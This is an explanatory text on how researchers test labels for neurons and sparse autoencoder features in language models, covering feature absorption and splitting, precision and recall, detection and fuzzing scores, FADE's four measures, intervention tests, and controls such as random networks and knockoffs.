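Researchers train sparse autoencoders to give each meaning its own feature, but this doesn't always succeed, as the feature for "5" and personal names showed. The problem may be worst in the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's share of the total activation on a token,

$$\rho_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|} ,$$

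in hundreds of SAEs. They found that the features with the largest average shares were harder to interpret and more often redundant than the rest. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the activation on a token, out of dictionaries with between 4,000 and 128,000 features. In some SAEs they accounted for more than 30%.

An average label score weights each of these ten features the same as a feature that is almost never active, so a dictionary can have good labels on average while the features that appear most often in explanations have poor ones. The result would be stronger if the same pattern held for attribution scores, because a feature can account for a large share of the activation without having a large effect on the output.

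A random test set can fail to expose a wrong label for a rare feature. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. There is a 99% chance that it is never active in a random set of 100 tokens, in which case any label that predicts inactivity on all of them would pass.

A feature can also respond to a word even though its label describes an idea. Language models often write "wait" when they notice a mistake in their reasoning and go back, so a feature for that word could easily be labelled "reconsidering a plan" if the label is based on such texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, point out that a feature of this kind is also active on "Please wait by the entrance". When they removed such verbal cues from reasoning texts, two ordinary types of SAE detected less than 5% of backtracking cases,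 while an SAE trained on averages over 32 to 512 tokens detected 66%. Training on longer stretches of text may therefore produce features that better fit labels describing ideas, although an average over a whole passage can't show which word activated the feature.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a feature with one clear meaning may cover less than its label suggests. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one, so "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two features in Gemma 2 2B for tokens that begin with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. Such splitting does little harm if the labels mention the difference, but "words beginning with L" would be too broad a label for either feature.

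Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that is active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word supplies the first-letter information instead.

The sparsity penalty can stop a general feature from activating on a specific word that fits it. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" by a direction $p$ and "short" by a direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the vector for "short" is $p + c$. Two features with these directions can rebuild the vector exactly, with an activation of 1 each and 2 in total. A single feature with direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ can do the same with an activation of about 1.41. Training penalises total activation, so it favours the single feature, and the general "begins with S" feature does not activate on "short". The combined feature is accurate because "short" always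 begins with S. If $c$ sometimes occurred without $p$, the combined feature would wrongly add $p$.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. A general concept was present in 25% of the inputs, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The feature for the general concept did not activate when the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the general concept. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them correctly.

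They also tested the "short" feature in Gemma. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "begins with S" direction as the general feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After they removed the "begins with S" component from its direction, setting it to zero had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" feature carried the information about the letter.

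Top-activating examples can't reveal absorption, because they never include passages where the feature should have activated but didn't. An attribution graph for the spelling of "short" would show a feature labelled "the word 'short'" but none for the letter S. This gap matters even more when someone uses a feature as a detector, because a feature labelled "threats of violence" might miss a kind of threat that has its own feature.

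Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts a case only when the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly has the largest effect. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to a later token.

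First letters make a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes arranging features in a hierarchy, still uses this test. Most of the concepts people care about, such as deception, have no comparable list of right answers, so nobody knows how often features for those concepts have similar gaps.

### When one concept looks like several

Clustering can also produce the opposite error, splitting a single abstract meaning. One neuron in a ResNet classifier seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. Grouping the images by appearance separates the windmills from the dogs. Dreyer and colleagues point out that this raises the question of whether the goal is to separate things that look different or things the model treats differently.

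Grouping a feature's examples by cause can still split related examples into separate clusters. *Circuit Insights* describes a feature that is active on colours and sometimes materials, mostly in descriptions of clothes and objects. With its usual settings, CircuitLens produced one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black containers, and left out white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. With a looser definition of which sentences count as neighbours, it put all of them in one cluster. The single cluster seems better, because the same earlier features for colours and materials contributed in every case.

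Methods with a fixed number of clusters split every unit, even one that responds to only one thing. PRISM always produces five labels, but if the labels are similar, the unit may respond to only one thing. For a neuron that responds to units of time, almost all of the five labels mentioned time. Foote's method arranges the examples in a tree, so readers can see, for example, that two clusters about numbers of events are closer to each other than to the other clusters.

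Splitting too much is usually less harmful than splitting too little, because a reader can merge two narrow labels but can't recover a meaning that the label left out. Too much splitting can still mislead readers, though. Someone who sees "white clothes" in an explanation of a sentence about a lab coat may conclude that the model has a unit for white clothes, when it only has one for colours.

New examples can help decide whether two clusters belong together. If the colour feature is just as active on "a purple flowerpot", which fits neither cluster, a single label for colours is better. In the bank example, a researcher would have to rule out that the unit just responds to the word "freeze", and could start with two sentences that don't contain it: "The bank blocked her account" and "It was ten below zero and the pond was solid ice". If the unit is inactive on both, its label should probably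 be the word "freeze". If it is active on both, the clusters have separate causes and need separate labels.

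## Tests of labels on new text, by intervention and against controls

The sentences about the blocked account and the frozen pond are a small test on new text. A researcher uses the label to predict whether a unit will be active on a passage that wasn't used to write the label, then runs the model to check. This kind of test can confirm that a unit fires on X. To confirm that the unit pushes the output towards Y, the researcher has to raise its activation and look at the output. To confirm that the model uses the unit to do Z, the researcher has to remove or replace its activation on ordinary text. Each kind of test also needs a control, because a score means little without the score of a random label, a random unit or an untrained model for comparison.

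### Precision and recall

Take a neuron that is active in 50 of 1,000 sentences and has the label "days of the week". A day of the week occurs in 40 of the sentences, and the neuron is active in 30 of those 40. The label's precision is the share of the sentences fitting the label in which the neuron is active. Its recall is the share of the neuron's active sentences that fit the label. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

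$$P = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75, \qquad R = \frac{30}{50} = 0.60, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.67 .$$

A narrower and a broader label for the same neuron might do as follows.

| Label | Sentences that fit | Active among these | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wednesday" | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| "days of the week" | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| "words about time" | 180 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

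Precision alone would favour "Wednesday", and recall alone would favour "words about time". Perhaps the most common check of a label is to ask people whether a unit's top passages fit it, but this measures only recall, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, so a label as broad as "English words" would pass nearly every time. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is not much help either, because it is 97% for "days of the week" and would still be 95% for a label that predicted no activity at all.

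### Detection and fuzzing

The test that Paulo and colleagues call detection measures how well a label helps to tell active passages from inactive ones. They also use fuzzing, in which some tokens are marked and a model decides whether these are the tokens that activate the unit.

Comparing a label's fuzzing and detection scores can show what the label has left out. If a feature fires on "the" only in legal contracts, the label "the word 'the'" should do well at fuzzing, because the correct marks are all on "the". It should do badly at detection, because almost every English passage contains the word.

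People rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages, and Paulo and colleagues compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so fuzzing and detection seem to agree with people about as well as simulation does, or better. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge costs about $680 by fuzzing and $590 by detection, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper of two ways to run a simulation.

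Both scores can still be high for a label that is too broad, because half of the test passages are active ones. A label that fits 90% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones gets an accuracy of 92.5%. But if the feature is active on one passage in 1,000, then in a million passages the label fits 900 active ones and 49,950 inactive ones. Fewer than 2% of the passages that fit the label activate the feature. A good detection score therefore shows that the label separates the feature's passages from random text, but not that the feature fires whenever the label applies. Inactive passages that nearly fit the label would make a harder test, and Paulo and colleagues agree that the choice of inactive passages needs more work.

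Test sets can also be very small. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested each label on four active and four inactive passages. They scored it by the harmonic mean of the shares of active and inactive passages that the judge got right. One missed active passage lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.86. Using so few passages does little harm to an average over 1,000 features, which is what they wanted, but it makes each label's score very coarse.

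### Four ways for a label to fail

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a label. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore compute four:

- **Clarity**: A language model writes passages from the label, and the score compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on random passages. If it is low, the label is wrong or too imprecise for anyone to write text that activates the unit.
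- **Responsiveness**: A model rates real passages, some with high activations and some with lower ones, by whether the concept in the label is absent, partly present or clearly present. The score leaves out the middle group and compares activations in the other two. If it is low, the concept hardly affects the unit's activation.
- **Purity**: This uses the same ratings, but asks whether the passages with the highest activations all fit the label. If it is low, the unit also responds strongly to other things.
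- **Faithfulness**: The researchers change the unit's activation while the model continues random passages, and count the continuations that contain the concept. If the score is low, changing the unit does not produce more of the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which the passage with the concept has a higher activation than the one without it, the score is

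$$G = |2p - 1| ,$$

which is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9, and 0 when $p$ is 0.5. The absolute value means that a unit also scores well if its activation reliably falls when the concept appears.

Purity is an average over the passages that fit the label. With all passages ranked from highest to lowest activation, each fitting passage contributes the share of passages that fit, down to and including that passage. If the fitting passages are first, second and fifth out of five, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.6, and the purity is 0.87. If they are third, fourth and fifth, it is 0.48. This is average precision, with the activation as the prediction and the label as the truth. "Precision" therefore means the share of active passages that fit the label, which was the label's recall in the example about days of the week. The two conventions are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

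Faithfulness compares the best result of any change, $R_{\max}$, with the result $R_0$ when the unit is set to zero:

$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0} ,$$

or 0 if no change helps. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the unit off and in 28% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.2.

One of Puri and colleagues' examples is a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", with the label "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because passages that strongly activate it contain the word "belt", but its clarity is low because a model that writes about belts will mostly write about clothing. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers both its clarity and its purity.

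They also wrote labels from top passages for random samples of 1,000 units in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The average scores were:

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features, dictionary of about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE features, dictionary of about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

SAE features had purer activations than neurons but less clear labels, especially in the larger dictionary. Puri and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, because an explainer model is more likely to miss the exact concept when concepts are narrower, as with the "belt" feature.

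The faithfulness column is harder to compare between neurons and SAE features because the researchers intervened on them differently. They multiplied a neuron's existing activation, but for SAE features they started from the highest activation in the dataset. A neuron close to zero on a passage stays close to zero after multiplication, so the gentler intervention on neurons may explain much of the difference. The measure also doesn't count a neuron's suppression of a concept, and nobody checked whether the altered text still made sense. In another comparison on SAE features, labels based on promoted tokens had a faithfulness of 0.29, against 0.21 for labels based on passages. This agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who often found better output scores for labels based on promoted tokens.

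Leaving out the partly matching passages probably makes the task easier. On one large set, GPT-4o rated 24,766 passages as partly showing a concept and 19,716 as clearly showing it. Leaving out the first group would therefore remove more than half of the passages with any trace of the concept, including most of the borderline ones.

Despite these limits, the separate scores reveal errors that simulation misses. Puri and colleagues found that, among Choi and colleagues' labels for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons, the top 10% by simulation score had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average label, but worse purity. A label can thus have an excellent simulation score even if it omits a strong second meaning of the neuron.

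### Spoiling a correct label

Researchers can also test the scores themselves by damaging a correct label and checking that its score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores this way, using two kinds of damage. A label here is a list that records whether the concept is present in each text. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the "present" entries to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of "present" entries by adding random ones, to imitate a label that is too broad.

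They ran both tests on real units from vision and language models and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of units for some of the scores.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| Correlation on top and random texts | 87.8 | 60.3 |
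| Correlation on all texts | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |

Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests, with real units and with simulated ones. They were F1, correlation on all texts, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of texts where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

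Most failures occur because the concept is rare. Suppose a concept occurs in one text in 1,000, and the spoiled label wrongly marks another one in 1,000. A sample of 25 top texts and 25 random ones has only a 2.5% chance of including any of the wrongly marked texts, so the spoiled label usually gets exactly the same score as the correct one. Bills and colleagues based their simulation scores on this kind of sample. Detection on equal numbers of active and inactive passages is equivalent to balanced accuracy, which weights the two groups equally however rare one of them is, so it tends to miss the same errors.

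Generated text has the opposite weakness, because it can fail to reveal that a label is too narrow. If a neuron for days of the week is labelled "Wednesday", it will be active on all the sentences a model writes from that label, and the test won't show that it is also active on Fridays. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this bias towards narrow labels unavoidable if all the text comes from the label. The bias affects FADE's clarity score and the sentence test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and it matters most for units with several meanings.

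Passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairings above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation on all texts had the highest average, 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the same correlation on top and random texts. Using all texts therefore helps a lot even when nobody has deliberately spoiled the labels, though neurons with one known class are much easier to describe than most units inside a language model.

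### A strict test of GPT-4's neuron labels

Few studies have counted both kinds of error for a large set of published labels. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did so for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels had all scored at least 0.8 in simulation. To find false predictions of activity, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each into a sentence. To find missed activity, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

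The labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an average F1 of 0.56. On average, a neuron was inactive on about a third of the cases its label covered, and its label missed half of the cases that activated it. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

Part of the error may come from the threshold. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written its labels to describe strong activations. A threshold halfway up the range would probably have raised recall and lowered precision. But the result is still evidence against reading "days of the week" in the ordinary sense and expecting the neuron to respond to Thursdays.

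The simulation score did not help to tell good labels from bad ones, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a strong correlation was unlikely in so narrow a range. Still, a score of 0.8 evidently doesn't guarantee a good label. Huang and colleagues also attribute the problem to the rarity of some tokens. If a neuron is active only on "2000", the label "the years 2000 and 2001" will usually get a perfect score, because the five random passages in the test will hardly ever include "2001".

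A control shows that some of these labels give little information about a particular neuron. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activations of a few neurons, whether a text fitted a label. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60 if they chose the neuron by its label and 0.29 if they chose it at random. With 16 neurons, it was 0.73 and 0.69. Information about a typical concept is so widespread in a layer that the classifier does nearly as well with 16 random neurons as with 16 chosen by their labels.

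Some labels are also too vague to test. For example, the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" does not make clear whether to expect activity on a question mark. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language might work better than English. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) takes this approach, writing feature labels in a structured language and evaluating them with FADE's four measures.

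### Swapping a neuron's activation

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. They used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching on pairs of prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". If the rest of the model gets the year from a neuron, inserting that neuron's activation from the second prompt into the run on the first should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

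They chose tasks that depend on numbers, verbs, expressions of time or places, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense or naming a capital. Of the GPT-4 labels, 27% are about these concepts. For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had given them a label about the concept, then swapped a growing share of them, from the top 1% to the whole layer. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons, and with the neurons whose activations best distinguished the concept's words from the other words in the test prompts.

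On most tasks, including verb tense, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons with labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The model therefore used some neurons more than others for these tasks, but the labels did not identify them.

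An accurate label can fail this test. For example, "years" is an accurate label for a neuron with an activation of 5 on every year, but swapping its activation between two years changes nothing. The comparison group also had an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose it using the test prompts. They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so the failure is as much evidence about single neurons as about their labels. Other neurons may compensate when an accurately labelled neuron is changed, which is a reason to test whole groups of neurons, as in the circuit graphs.

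### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues used integrated gradients to score BERT's feed-forward neurons on sentences with a missing word, such as the capital of a country. They kept the neurons that scored highly on several different wordings of the same fact. Suppressing these neurons made the correct word less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The researchers took this as evidence that the neurons express the fact.

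In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues accept that such interventions have effects but dispute the name "knowledge neuron". They found that the same methods also locate and edit grammatical behaviour, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They argue that the feed-forward weights store patterns that help produce certain words, and that this does not amount to storing knowledge.

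The disagreement is mostly about what the label means. The intervention supports the label "this neuron raises the probability of 'Paris' in sentences like these". To support "this neuron stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France", the intervention should also affect the model's answers to questions that require the fact but have a different answer, such as which country has Paris as its capital.

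### Neurons for a language

*CRANE*, from January 2026, directly compares choosing neurons by relevance with choosing them by activation. Le and Li computed the relevance of each neuron in Llama 2 7B on English, Chinese and Vietnamese texts. They then selected neurons whose relevance had high kurtosis in one language but not in the others. Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme and the rest are close to the average. They switched off each language's set of neurons and tested the model in all three languages. For comparison, they also switched off sets of the same size chosen at random or by LAPE, which is based on how often a neuron is active in each language.

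The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a separate multiple-choice test for each language.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| "English", by relevance | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| "English", by activation | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| "English", random set | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| "Chinese", by relevance | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
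| "Chinese", by activation | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| "Chinese", random set | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| "Vietnamese", by relevance | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| "Vietnamese", by activation | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| "Vietnamese", random set | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Switching off neurons chosen by activation did little damage, mostly less than switching off random neurons, so a neuron's being active mainly on English text is no evidence that the model needs it for English. For English and Vietnamese, switching off neurons chosen by relevance did far more damage than switching off those chosen by activation or at random.

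The language names are much less well supported. Each test question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Without the "Vietnamese" neurons, the model dropped to the level of guessing in Vietnamese, but it also lost half of its margin above guessing in English and two thirds of it in Chinese. Most of these neurons may be important in general. The "Chinese" set failed outright, since removing it lowered the Chinese result by 1.6 points, while removing the random set lowered it by 3.0. On Le and Li's own combined measure, the "Chinese" set scored 0.078 and the random set 0.153, although they write that CRANE beat the other methods in every setting.

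The evidence for "Vietnamese" is stronger in the chat version of the model, which Le and Li did not use to select the set. Intervening on the same set in that version lowered the Vietnamese result from 40.7% to 28.7%, and the English and Chinese results by only two to three points. Le and Li report no results for random sets in the chat version, and for only one random set per language in the original, so it is hard to tell how much these results vary by chance.

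### Labels for an untrained network

Besides random units, an untrained network can serve as a control. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, then labelled and scored the features in the usual way. The models were versions of Pythia with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, according to the survey by Feldhus and Kopf, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels. The features of the random transformers also received good scores.

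A label can be correct even for a feature of a random transformer. The transformer still starts from a separate vector for each token, and its random layers generally turn different vectors into different vectors, so an SAE can find a direction for "tea". The feature's top passages will all contain "tea", an explainer model will write "the word 'tea'", and the label will pass a test on new text because the feature does fire on "tea".

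But the result does show that good label scores aren't enough to conclude, as is common, that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, because an untrained model has learned none. To support that conclusion, a trained model's features would have to score better than a random model's, or have labels that a random model could not produce. Random weights seem unlikely to yield a feature for sarcasm, for instance. An average score over a dictionary combines such features with those for single words, so comparing scores by type of label would be more informative.

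Interventions may distinguish trained units from random ones better than activations do. Paulo and colleagues scored labels for features in Gemma 2 9B by steering the model and measuring how much the steered text, compared with normal text, raised the probability that another model assigned to the label. They used two controls: an SAE with random weights, and the real SAE with its labels shuffled. Real features with their own labels scored higher than both, and their lead over random features grew with stronger steering. One real feature makes the model write about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. Unlike the control used by Heap and colleagues, the random-SAE control kept the trained model and randomised only the SAE. It shows that the trained directions have more describable effects than random directions in the same model.

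### Knockoffs and false discoveries

Testing many units also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 512 features for a link to whether a film review is positive or negative, and none has one, about 26 will still appear linked by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The passages that activate those features most strongly may then suggest convincing labels.

Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A program creates an artificial copy of each feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no extra information about the reviews. A classifier then learns to predict whether a review is positive from the originals and the copies together. If it gives feature $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its copy the weight $\tilde\beta_j$,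 the feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j| .$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with a score of $-t$ or lower is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have a score of $t$ or higher. The method selects all features with scores of at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1 .$$

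This should keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10% or less.

Enkhbayar applied it to the 512 most active features of an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It selected 129 features with a threshold of 0.158, so under the rule at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution, and Enkhbayar generated them as if the activations followed a bell curve. SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero, so the true error rate could be higher than 10%. The conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, and two features that carry the same information can each make the other look unnecessary. Enkhbayar also interprets the features with the most negative scores as misleading patterns,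 although chance alone would produce some negative scores among useless features.

"Real" in the title means only that the 129 features help predict whether a review is positive. This doesn't show whether Pythia uses them or what their labels should be. But the same filter could be used to test labels. If someone marked which of several thousand texts mention the weather, knockoffs could select the features that carry information about the weather beyond what the other features provide. If a feature labelled "weather" were not selected, its label would need rechecking.
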